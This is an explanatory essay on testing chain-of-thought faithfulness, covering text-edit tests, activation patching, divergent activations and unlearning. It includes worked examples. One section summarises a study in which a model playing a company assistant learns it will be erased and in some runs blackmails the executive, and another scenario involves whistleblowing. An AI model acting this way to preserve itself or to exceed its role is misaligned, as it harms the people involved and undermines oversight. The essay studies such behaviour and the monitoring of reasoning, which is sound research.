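# Do internal tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness avoid the off-distribution problem? Unnatural activations and collateral damage in patching, ablation and unlearning

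## Why researchers moved from editing the reasoning text to changing the model's internals

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question. Users would like to read the chain of thought as an explanation of the answer, and some safety proposals rely on a person or a second program checking it for signs of trouble. Its usefulness for both purposes depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought can look sensible and still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached its answer in a different way.

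Since 2023, researchers have tested faithfulness mainly by editing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Newer tests change the model's activations or weights instead, and some proponents say this avoids the off-distribution problem with edited text.

### An example, and the parts of a model

A model asked "Can an astronaut on the Moon hear a bell ringing ten metres away?" might write that sound needs air or other matter to travel through, that the Moon has almost no air, and that the sound therefore does not reach the astronaut. It then answers "No". If the chain of thought is faithful, these facts about sound and air produced the answer. But the model may have seen many similar questions in training and linked "Moon" and "hear" directly to "No". In that case, the written steps are true and relevant but did not produce the answer.

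To process the question, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence. The computation then runs through a stack of layers, and at every layer and every position the model computes a vector of numbers, the activation or hidden state. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, write the step from one layer to the next as

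$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the activation at position $i$ and layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{l}$ comes from a small network (a multilayer perceptron) that works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

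The weights are the numbers that determine what attention and the small networks do to their inputs. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every question. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, and once the weights are fixed, that text determines all of them. Roughly speaking, the weights store the general knowledge that sound needs a medium to travel through, while an activation at the word "Moon" may carry the information that this question is about an airless place.

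### The text-edit tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the four edits that most later work builds on. They sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. The chains averaged four sentences.

In a truncation test, researchers cut the chain of thought after a given sentence and have the model answer immediately. If it already answers "No" after the first sentence about sound, the remaining sentences did not determine its answer.

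In the added-mistakes test, a second model writes a wrong version of one sentence in the reasoning, and the original model continues from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

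Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the chain. In this test, a stable result is evidence that the chain is faithful, because it suggests that the original wording did not carry hidden information useful to the model.

The filler test replaces the whole chain of thought with a row of "..." tokens. Extra tokens give the model extra computation, so if filler improves accuracy, the model can do useful work that its written reasoning does not reveal.

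Truncation changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, and filler did not improve it. Long filler slightly lowered accuracy on two sets. Lanham and colleagues noted that such sequences may lie outside what the model saw in training, so the worry about unnatural text dates back to the tests themselves. They also acknowledged a deeper limit, that they had no separate access to the model's real reasoning and so could not check any of the four tests against it.

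Researchers still use these edits, with changes. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply all four but measure the drop in the original answer's probability, which picks up effects too small to change the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the filler test a new meaning, counting a chain as faithful when replacing it with filler changes the answer. It uses a single "..." as the filler because repeated filler gave less reliable measurements.

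Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to supply the missing check. They made pairs of altered models, for instance one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and one that treats London as the capital. Both answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that cites Berlin is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. A useful metric should rank the faithful explanation higher. Across four tasks, the metrics they tested, including the four text edits, often did no better than chance. However, in the main experiments Zaman and Srivastava altered the models by placing the new fact in the prompt, and they scored explanations constructed for the test, so this check also relied on text that the models had not written.

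Two objections could account for such poor results. They call for different remedies, and it helps to keep them apart.

### The unnatural-text objection

An edited chain of thought may be text that the model would almost never write, and the model's answer may then be a reaction to how unusual the text is. If the model ignores an edited sentence because it is out of place, the tester wrongly concludes that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. An unusual sentence can also disrupt the model and change its answer, which leads the tester to conclude wrongly that the answer depended on the reasoning.

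Models process their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is low when the model is confident and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. In models trained to act as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own output than on text from elsewhere. The activations differed too. When G. and Lindsey replaced a model's replies with another model's and kept the chat format fixed, the directions that encoded surprise and uncertainty were nearly perpendicular to those for the model's own replies.

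Some models can also recognise an insertion when asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, with no false alarms. Models often drifted back towards their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. This is a more serious problem for text edits, because a tester who sees only the unchanged answer cannot tell whether the model drifted back or the reasoning text never affected its answer.

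*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) directly compares natural and unnatural edits to the reasoning text. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text after the preceding reasoning, and off-policy otherwise. In the main scenario, the model plays an assistant at a fictional firm and learns from company email that an executive will erase it and is having an affair. Some chains of thought end with the model blackmailing him. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

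Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into these chains at the five positions where the existing sentences most influenced the outcome. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' chains and from the same model's chains in other runs. For the on-policy version, called resampling, they let the model continue from the chosen position many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended meaning.

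The off-policy sentences left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing almost where they were. Resampled sentences lowered them far more, in some cases by 100%. Randomly chosen positions gave a similar pattern. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the text right around each insertion, and repeated this part on mathematics problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / change of plan | Mathematics: no effect / change of plan |
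|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

(In the remaining cases the model acknowledged the sentence and kept its plan.)

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as a resampled one. The large difference between their effects on final behaviour must therefore arise mostly later in the chain. This fits Macar and colleagues' observation that models often quickly override sentences they did not write.

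The results were different in mathematics, where handwritten sentences had no local effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences. Resampled sentences still had the highest average effect score (3.84 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The algebra and science questions in the 2023 tests are probably more like these mathematics problems than like the blackmail scenario, so the failure of handwritten sentences in that scenario does not by itself discredit the 2023 results.

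It is also unclear why resampled sentences have stronger effects, because resampling makes sentences more relevant as well as more natural. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. Macar and colleagues also had an automated agent write sentences using the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had weaker effects than resampled ones, so probable wording alone does not explain the difference.

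### The reconstruction objection

*Thought Branches* describes another difficulty, which persists even when the wording is natural. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, the model often restated the same idea later, so they had to resample repeatedly until it no longer appeared. Planning statements were the hardest to remove. Readers can see when an idea returns in the text, but the model can also recover it internally, where they can't see it.

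This is the central complaint of Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Deleting the sentence about sound needing air from the Moon example leaves the fact in the model's weights, so the model can still retrieve it and answer "No". A text-edit test then classifies the sentence as unused, even if the model relied on that fact both times. Added mistakes can mislead in the other direction. Given the false step that sound travels well through a vacuum, a model may follow the text and answer "Yes", which reveals little about how it reached "No" on its own.

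Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often an error in one reasoning step leads to a wrong answer. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step, cut the chain there, and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, the error carried through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (broad knowledge), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). On GSM8K, the model silently passed over the altered step 94.5% of the time. Changing the automated judge's instructions affected how many continuations were classed as silently passing over the error rather than openly correcting it, but not the share in which the error carried through.

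Jia and Mu concede that their edits are unnatural, so the other objection, that the model was rejecting foreign text, might also explain these numbers. Their controlled comparison is evidence against that being the main cause. When they changed only numbers and operations, 64.5% of errors carried through on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, about sixteen times the share on GSM8K. A model that was only rejecting foreign text should reject the same kind of edit about equally often on both benchmarks. A model that can work out the right step for itself would behave as Gemma did. The comparison is not conclusive, because a wrong number is also easier to notice in an easy problem. It also does not show that the missing information came from the weights alone, because the model could still see the question and all its figures.

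Resampling makes the inserted text natural but leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not address the reconstruction objection. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text edits measure contextual faithfulness, which is how much the answer depends on the reasoning text in the model's context. They contrast it with parametric faithfulness, which is how much the answer depends on the knowledge in the weights that a reasoning step expresses. To measure parametric faithfulness, they propose FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), which trains the model to make one step less likely and checks whether the model's answer changes. Sun and colleagues point out that parametric faithfulness is also limited, because it covers only knowledge stated in the chain and misses influences that the chain leaves out.

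Contextual faithfulness is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. It concerns how a model responds to text it did not write, which matters to someone who wants to know whether a false search result in the middle of a chain would change the answer. Jia and Mu defend their edits partly on this ground.

### The argument for internal tests

Yeo and colleagues make the most explicit case that internal tests escape the unnatural-text objection. Their metric, Causal Faithfulness, transfers activations between runs of a model, and they present it as "avoiding out-of-distribution concerns". Spelled out, the general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

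1. A text-edit test makes the model respond to text outside the range it naturally writes.
2. An internal intervention leaves the written reasoning as the model produced it.
3. Internal interventions therefore avoid the off-distribution problem.

Many edits make the reasoning text unnatural, but to differing degrees. A row of dots is far from anything a model writes as reasoning. A truncated chain consists entirely of the model's own words, and only the early demand for an answer is unusual. *LIFT* (2025), which describes a training method for faithfulness, recommends truncation as an independent measure because it mitigates the distortion that an unnatural step can introduce. Resampled sentences are hardly unnatural at all, so a researcher worried only about unnatural text can keep working with text and resample, though this takes considerable computation.

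Internal interventions generally leave the reasoning text unedited, although Yeo and colleagues' method also swaps words in the question for one of its runs.

The trouble lies in the step to the conclusion. The premises concern natural text, while the conclusion concerns everything that could be off-distribution. A model also has a natural range of activations and an original set of weights. Write $t$ for the text, $\theta$ for the weights and $h$ for all the activations together. In an ordinary run the text and the weights fix the activations:

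$$h = F(t, \theta)$$

A text edit replaces $t$ with another text $t'$. The new text may be strange, and G. and Lindsey found that the activations shift with it. But the original weights still compute every activation in the usual way, from a text that someone could give the model.

Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, lacks that guarantee. Suppose a researcher overwrites the activation at "Moon" with the one from the same question asked about the Earth. The inserted vector is natural in the run it came from, but the model computed the surrounding activations from "Moon", so the later layers receive a mixture of the two. There may be no text $t$ for which $F(t, \theta)$ gives that mixture.

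Unlearning keeps the equation intact and changes the weights $\theta$. If a researcher trains the model until "sound needs air" becomes improbable, every later activation comes from weights that the original model never had. The model also uses these weights to process other sentences about sound and many other subjects. When the altered model answers "Yes" to the Moon question, it may have lost the fact in that step or something else that the researcher did not intend to remove.

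The two premises support only the conclusion that internal interventions avoid unnatural text. FUR arguably also has an advantage on reconstruction, because it edits the parameters from which the model would retrieve a deleted fact. Researchers need different evidence to show that an internal test avoids the whole off-distribution problem. For patching, they would have to show that the altered activations stay within the range the model produces on ordinary inputs, or that leaving that range did not cause the result. For unlearning, they would have to show that the update removed the target step and little else.

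## What makes an activation unnatural, and when that undermines a conclusion

To judge whether a patch keeps a model within its normal range of activations, researchers need to define that range. They also need to know when leaving it matters, because some departures don't affect the conclusion. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines both problems for interventions on neural networks in general, and its arguments apply to any faithfulness test that patches activations.

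### The natural set

When a model runs on many ordinary texts, each text produces one vector at a given layer and token position. Grant and colleagues define the natural set $\mathcal{S}$ as the support of the distribution of these vectors, which is roughly all the vectors that ordinary inputs can produce there. They write $\mathcal{S}_K$ for the vectors from inputs of one class $K$, such as questions to which the model answers "Yes".

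Whether an activation is natural depends on which texts count as ordinary. An activation from a poem about the Moon may lie outside the natural set for school science questions but inside the natural set for English text as a whole. Researchers see only a sample of the natural set, so they have to estimate its shape. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a way to remove a concept from a model's activations, assumes that natural activations occupy a structured region with fewer dimensions than the full space. It models this region as a manifold, so off-manifold activations are those outside it.

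Even with the set fixed, an activation can be natural in one respect and unnatural in another. For example, the earlier patch puts the "Earth" activation into the Moon question, and a researcher might expect it to change the answer to "Yes". The inserted vector is natural by itself.

The vector should also be natural for its class or context. Grant and colleagues include this in their definition, calling a patched activation divergent if it lies outside $\mathcal{S}_K$, where $K$ is the class the researcher meant to produce. A vector that occurs only in runs ending in "No" would fail this check even though the model produces it often. The Earth activation passes because it comes from a run that ended in "Yes".

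It may still be unnatural together with the other activations in the run, which the model computed from "Moon".

### How natural parts make an unnatural whole

Many patches replace only some of the numbers in a vector. Grant and colleagues prove that this can produce an unnatural vector even when both of the original vectors are natural. Imagine a layer with two coordinates, whose natural set is a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, and the distance of this point from the centre is

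$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The new point is well outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has a value that occurs naturally.

Every coordinate patch stays inside the set exactly when the set is a Cartesian product, meaning that it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Patching in one coordinate at a time can produce any such combination, so a set that no patch can leave must already contain them all. If the set is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Patches can therefore leave balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes. A change of coordinates could straighten a tilted box, but no rotation turns a ball into a box. When patches can leave a set, some pairs of natural points give an unnatural mixture, but others may not. For example, two points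 near the centre of the disc can exchange coordinates and stay inside it.

Replacing the whole vector at a position avoids this problem, but only for that vector. The activations from all positions at one layer can be joined into one long vector. Replacing the activation at a single position is a partial patch of that long vector, so the same argument applies. The result would always be natural only if every activation that occurs at one position could occur with every activation at the others. Attention rules this out in practice because it makes later positions depend on earlier ones.

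Grant and colleagues also give an example in which each number is natural and only the combination is not. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and the sign of $y$ determines the decision. On natural inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ settle the sign. One natural state is $[1, 1, 1, 1]$, which gives $y = 1$. Another is $[3, 3, -1, -1]$, which gives $y = -1$. Copying $h_2$ from the latter into the former produces $[1, 3, 1, 1]$, and now $y = 1 - 3 + 1 = -1$. The decision flips, and $y$ even takes the exact value it had in the source run. A researcher would conclude that the decision depends on $h_2$, when on natural inputs $h_1$ always cancels its effect. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. It requires two rows of an earlier weight matrix to be multiples of each other,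 or inputs that vary in only a few directions.

The effect of patching one component can also depend on the states of other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find that the usual estimate of a component's effect includes an interaction term that measures this dependence. They prove that the term grows with the distance between the original and patched activations. It is negligible where the model is nearly affine between them, meaning its output is close to a weighted sum plus a constant.

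This is some reassurance about small patches, but it does not cover the cancellation example. In that example, $y$ is exactly a weighted sum, so changing $h_2$ has the same effect whatever the other numbers are, and the interaction is zero. The patch still misleads because, on natural inputs, $h_2$ never changes without $h_1$.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, constructed a harder case inside real language models. They added an artificial pathway that acts through 128 neurons and limited each neuron to the range it covers on their test prompts, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. Only the combination of values is unnatural, so checking whether each neuron is within its range detects nothing.

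### Departures measured in language models

These arguments show that patched activations can leave the natural set. Grant and colleagues also checked whether they do so with three common methods.

Mean-difference patching takes the difference between the average activations under two conditions and adds it to an activation. Grant and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. They used 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

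A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that encodes an activation as a small number of features and then rebuilds the activation from them. The intervention replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one. The comparison for this intervention used 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model.

Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of the activation space that concentrates a chosen variable in a few coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between runs. The comparison here used 1,000 vectors from a Llama-based model.

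They measured the difference with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into another. Their baseline was the natural vectors that each intervention was supposed to imitate. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than this baseline. This was true even of mean-difference patching, which changes an activation along a single direction and controls the model's behaviour with high accuracy.

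The result shows that the problem is common but gives little indication of how serious it is. Grant and colleagues stress that a measured departure does not make the method or the original study's claims wrong. They also found that the distance did not always match how separate the two sets looked when plotted. The measure compares vectors only at the place of the intervention. If a patch copies a whole natural activation from another run, the inserted vector is natural by itself, so the measure would miss its mismatch with neighbouring activations.

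A distance is also hard to interpret without a sense of scale. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows Grant and colleagues' advice to report the departure, and does so in two ways. Its intervention moved the activation by 1.5 to 3.6% of its length at depth 3 and by 5.3 to 14.3% at depth 25. The movement was 0.06 to 0.13 of the natural spread between prompts at depth 3 and at most 0.60 of it at depth 25. The comparison with the spread is more useful because it relates the change to the differences that ordinary prompts produce. By contrast, Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Even a small movement, however, can take the activation off a thin manifold if it points in the wrong direction.

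### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some changes to an activation cannot affect what follows. Write $\psi$ for the part of the network after the intervention and $v$ for the change to the activation. The change lies in the behavioural null-space if, for every natural activation $x$ under consideration,

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$$

Grant and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with the matrix

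$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Wv = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the next layer applies $W$ and $Wv = 0$, adding $v$ doesn't change that layer's output. Similarly, if a unit outputs zero for all negative inputs, pushing its input from -1 to -5 may take it far outside its natural range without changing its output.

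Divergence can also be harmless when the model uses the altered numbers. Suppose two variables rise and fall together, and the next layer uses only the sign of the second. The second is always near 1 when the first is low and near 3 when the first is high. A patch might combine a high first value with a second value of 1, a pair the model never produces by itself. But 1 and 3 have the same sign, so the output is the same as before, and the patch has correctly located the variable that the layer uses.

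In pernicious divergence, an intervention produces its result in a way the model does not naturally use. This often involves a hidden pathway, which Grant and colleagues define as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention.

Whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found "a" computational pathway that does something from claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. Activating a hidden pathway undermines the second claim but not the first, since the pathway exists and does what the researcher says.

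The matrix example has a similar complication. The total effect of $v$ is zero, but the products that add up to it are 1 and -1 in one row and 2 and -2 in the other. The change therefore doesn't affect claims about the layer's output, but it may undermine claims about the separate terms. For this reason, Grant and colleagues deny that any complete list of harmless changes could hold for every claim.

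A conclusion about faithfulness is a claim of the stronger kind because it concerns the computation that actually produced the answer. Finding some internal change at a reasoning step that can alter the answer is not enough to support it. Liu and Chen's definition of pernicious divergence suits such conclusions. An intervention is pernicious for claims about the natural mechanism if the decision depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

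### A network small enough to check by hand

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how mean-difference patching can activate a hidden pathway. It has four inputs and three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)\\
s &= u_1 + u_2 + u_3
\end{aligned}
$$

If the score $s$ is above zero, the network chooses class A, and otherwise it chooses class B. Each class has two natural states. The average of the class-A states is $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$ and the average of the class-B states is $[0, 0, 1, 0.5]$, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is

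$$\delta = [0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0,\; -0.5]$$

Adding $\delta$ to the two class-B states should turn them into class-A states. The table shows the full calculation, and its last row gives the average of the class-A states.

| State | Inputs | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
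| Class B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch flips the decision both times, so a researcher who looks only at the output would conclude that $\delta$ captures how the network represents the difference between the classes.

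In case 1 this conclusion is unsafe, because the network reaches the expected answer through a hidden pathway. The whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural states. $u_3$ subtracts $x_4$, so it becomes active when the patch lowers $x_4$ to -0.5, a value that $x_4$ never takes naturally.

In case 2, by contrast, $u_3$ stays at zero and the score comes from $u_1$. The three units take exactly the values they have in one of the natural class-A states, 0.25, 0 and 0, so everything after them proceeds as in a natural run. Grant and colleagues' claim that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-manifold circuit is true only of case 1. Case 2 would not count as pernicious under Liu and Chen's definition if we take the later computation to begin at the three units.

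However, the patched inputs in case 2 are still unnatural for class A. Both natural class-A states have $x_4 = 0$, but the patched state has $x_4 = 0.5$, left over from class B. This adds 0.25 to the input of $u_1$. Without it, the input would be zero and the decision would remain B. So case 2 supports the claim that $u_1$ can produce a class-A decision, but it does not show that the changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to produce one.

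### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the tester's examples do not reveal. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes, where the intervention looks safe in one set of contexts but alters behaviour in others.

They extend the small network with a third class, C, and a number $c$ that represents the context. The network now chooses the class with the highest score, with ties between A and B going to A:

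$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

For the patched state in case 1, $u_3 = 0.5$, so $y_A = 0.25$ and $y_C = c - 0.5$. The network chooses A when $c$ is below 0.75 and C when $c$ is above it. In the four natural states, $u_3 = 0$ and $y_C = c - 1$, so C cannot win unless $c$ exceeds 1.25. A tester whose contexts all have $c$ below 0.75 would see the patch work as intended. With $c = 1$, the same patch makes the network choose C, which no natural state would do in that context.

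Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and test their interventions in varied contexts. They accept that nobody can test every context, so a clean result doesn't rule out problems in untested ones.

### Projecting a patched activation back towards its class

As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of its intended class. The hull contains that class's natural activations and every weighted average of them. They report that this projection undoes the flip in the small network, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect.

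The calculation is correct, but the inference is doubtful. With only two natural states in class A, the hull is the line segment between them:

$$[t,\; 1 - t,\; 1,\; 0], \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The nearest point on this segment to either patched state is the midpoint, where $t = 0.5$. This point is the average of the class-A states, shown in the last row of the table. Its score is 0, so the network assigns it to class B.

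The midpoint is the only point on the segment where the score is not positive, because $u_1$ is active when $t$ is above 0.5 and $u_2$ is active when $t$ is below 0.5. Projection removes the effect because it happens to move both patched states to the one place in the hull where the network does not choose A. It also removes the effect in case 2, where the decision came from a unit that class A naturally uses. Losing the flip after projection therefore does not show whether a hidden pathway produced it.

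The projected point is not natural even by Grant and colleagues' own definition, because the natural set of class A contains only two states and the midpoint is neither of them. The hull matches the natural set only if that set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. In that case, projecting onto the hull returns a natural vector. If the activations of a class form a ring, the hull also includes the empty middle.

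Some evidence from language models suggests that an activation inside the convex hull of natural activations can still produce unnatural behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and moves activations from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along a curved surface fitted to the activations. The straight line stays inside the hull because it joins two natural activations, yet moving along it produced outputs far from those the model gives without intervention. Moving along the surface produced outputs much closer to them. These paths run between different answers, though, and the hull of a single class might cause less trouble.

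A stricter projection would replace the patched activation with the nearest activation that the model has produced for the class. In the small network, this would always yield class A, whatever vector the researcher had added, because both natural class-A states have positive scores. The test could no longer fail, so passing it would provide no evidence about $\delta$.

The zero at the midpoint also shows that unnatural activations can hide a real dependence. Suppose a researcher inserts the class-A average into a class-B run to test whether this layer carries the class. The answer does not change, so the researcher concludes that the layer does not carry the class, although the four natural states show that it does. Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with an average over many inputs, can hide a dependence in the same way. In a faithfulness test, this error would lead researchers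 to conclude that the answer did not depend on a reasoning step when it did.

Grant and colleagues' other suggestion, to check which units switch on only under the intervention, works better in this network. It flags $u_3$ in case 1 and finds nothing new in case 2. But it would miss the cancellation example, where no unit switches on, and Liu and Chen's pathway through 128 neurons that each stay within their usual range. Grant and colleagues also propose a training penalty that draws patched activations closer to natural ones, but they caution that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell harmful from harmless divergence for an arbitrary claim.

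## Patching the hidden states of reasoning tokens

Researchers do not yet have a general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, so the design of each patching test matters. Some tests replace the states of the reasoning tokens and check whether the answer gets worse. Others copy a reasoning state into a run without reasoning and check whether the answer improves. Causal Faithfulness, which Yeo and colleagues present as a metric that avoids off-distribution problems, instead patches the tokens of the question. It is a good starting point because it follows the standard procedure most closely.

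### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

The procedure needs three runs of the same model. For the Moon question with the answer "No", they would go as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original question. The researcher stores all the activations and records the probability of the answer, $p(y)$.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a changed question, for instance one with "Earth" in place of "Moon". The researcher records the new probability of the same answer, $p_*(y)$.
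3. In the patched run, the model reads the changed question again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at position $i$ and layer $l$ with the one from the clean run. The later layers continue from there and give the probability $p_{*,\,h_i^l}(y)$.

The total effect of changing the question is $p(y) - p_*(y)$. The indirect effect of one activation is the part of the lost probability that it restores:

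$$\mathrm{IE}(i, l) = p_{*,\,h_i^l}(y) - p_*(y)$$

Suppose "No" has probability 0.9 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The total effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the indirect effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so patching this single activation restores most of the probability lost in the corrupted run.

The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and for each position from the first changed word onward. Earlier positions need no patch because their activations are identical in the clean and corrupted runs.

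### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Yeo and colleagues apply this procedure to two outputs, an answer and an explanation that the model writes after the answer. Their experiments therefore do not cover chains of thought. The indirect effects on the answer fill a matrix $C_a$, with one entry for each position and layer. The effects on the explanation, averaged over its tokens, fill a second matrix $C_e$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

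$$\mathrm{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a \rVert \, \lVert C_e \rVert}$$

The cosine score runs from -1 to 1 and is high when the same activations matter for both the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. It does not depend on the absolute size of the effects. If two activations have effects of 0.4 and 0.1 on the answer and 0.04 and 0.01 on the explanation, the score is exactly 1. Yeo and colleagues chose the cosine because effects on an answer and on an explanation can differ greatly in size.

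A high score shows that the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the question at similar depths in the network, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation gives the right reason. For example, "the Moon has no air" and "the Moon is too cold for sound" both depend on the word "Moon", so they might produce similar matrices.

Yeo and colleagues tested six of Google's open Gemma-2 models on three datasets, with 100 questions from each. Models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher on Causal Faithfulness than the corresponding base models. On ComVE, a dataset of sensible and nonsensical statements, the smallest base model scored -0.06 and its instruction-trained version scored 0.44. CC-SHAP, an older metric that also compares the sources of the answer with those of the explanation, sometimes gave the opposite ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the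 largest base model scored 0.40 on CC-SHAP and its instruction-trained version 0.15, while their Causal Faithfulness scores were 0.34 and 0.37. The experiment included no models whose reasons for their answers were known, so it cannot show which metric was right.

### Noise and word replacement

Meng and colleagues (2022) used patching to find where a model stores facts. They corrupted the question by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent its subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed that this noise can disrupt the model's internal mechanism. If it does, inserting a clean activation may raise the probability of the answer just by undoing some of the damage. The researcher would then conclude that the activation carries information about the answer when it may not.

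Yeo and colleagues replace words instead of adding noise, so that the corrupted question has its own definite answer. They compared the two methods on ComVE with the smallest instruction-trained model. With noise, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, which suggests that it could no longer do the task. With word replacement, it gave the other answer the higher probability, which was correct for the new statement.

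This is good evidence for word replacement on ComVE, where each nonsensical statement comes with a sensible counterpart. For the other two datasets, Yeo and colleagues edited the questions by hand, and the results are less natural. One edit replaces "parents" with "action" in a question about what kind of parents make the happiest child. The new words must also have the same number of tokens as the old ones, which limits the choice.

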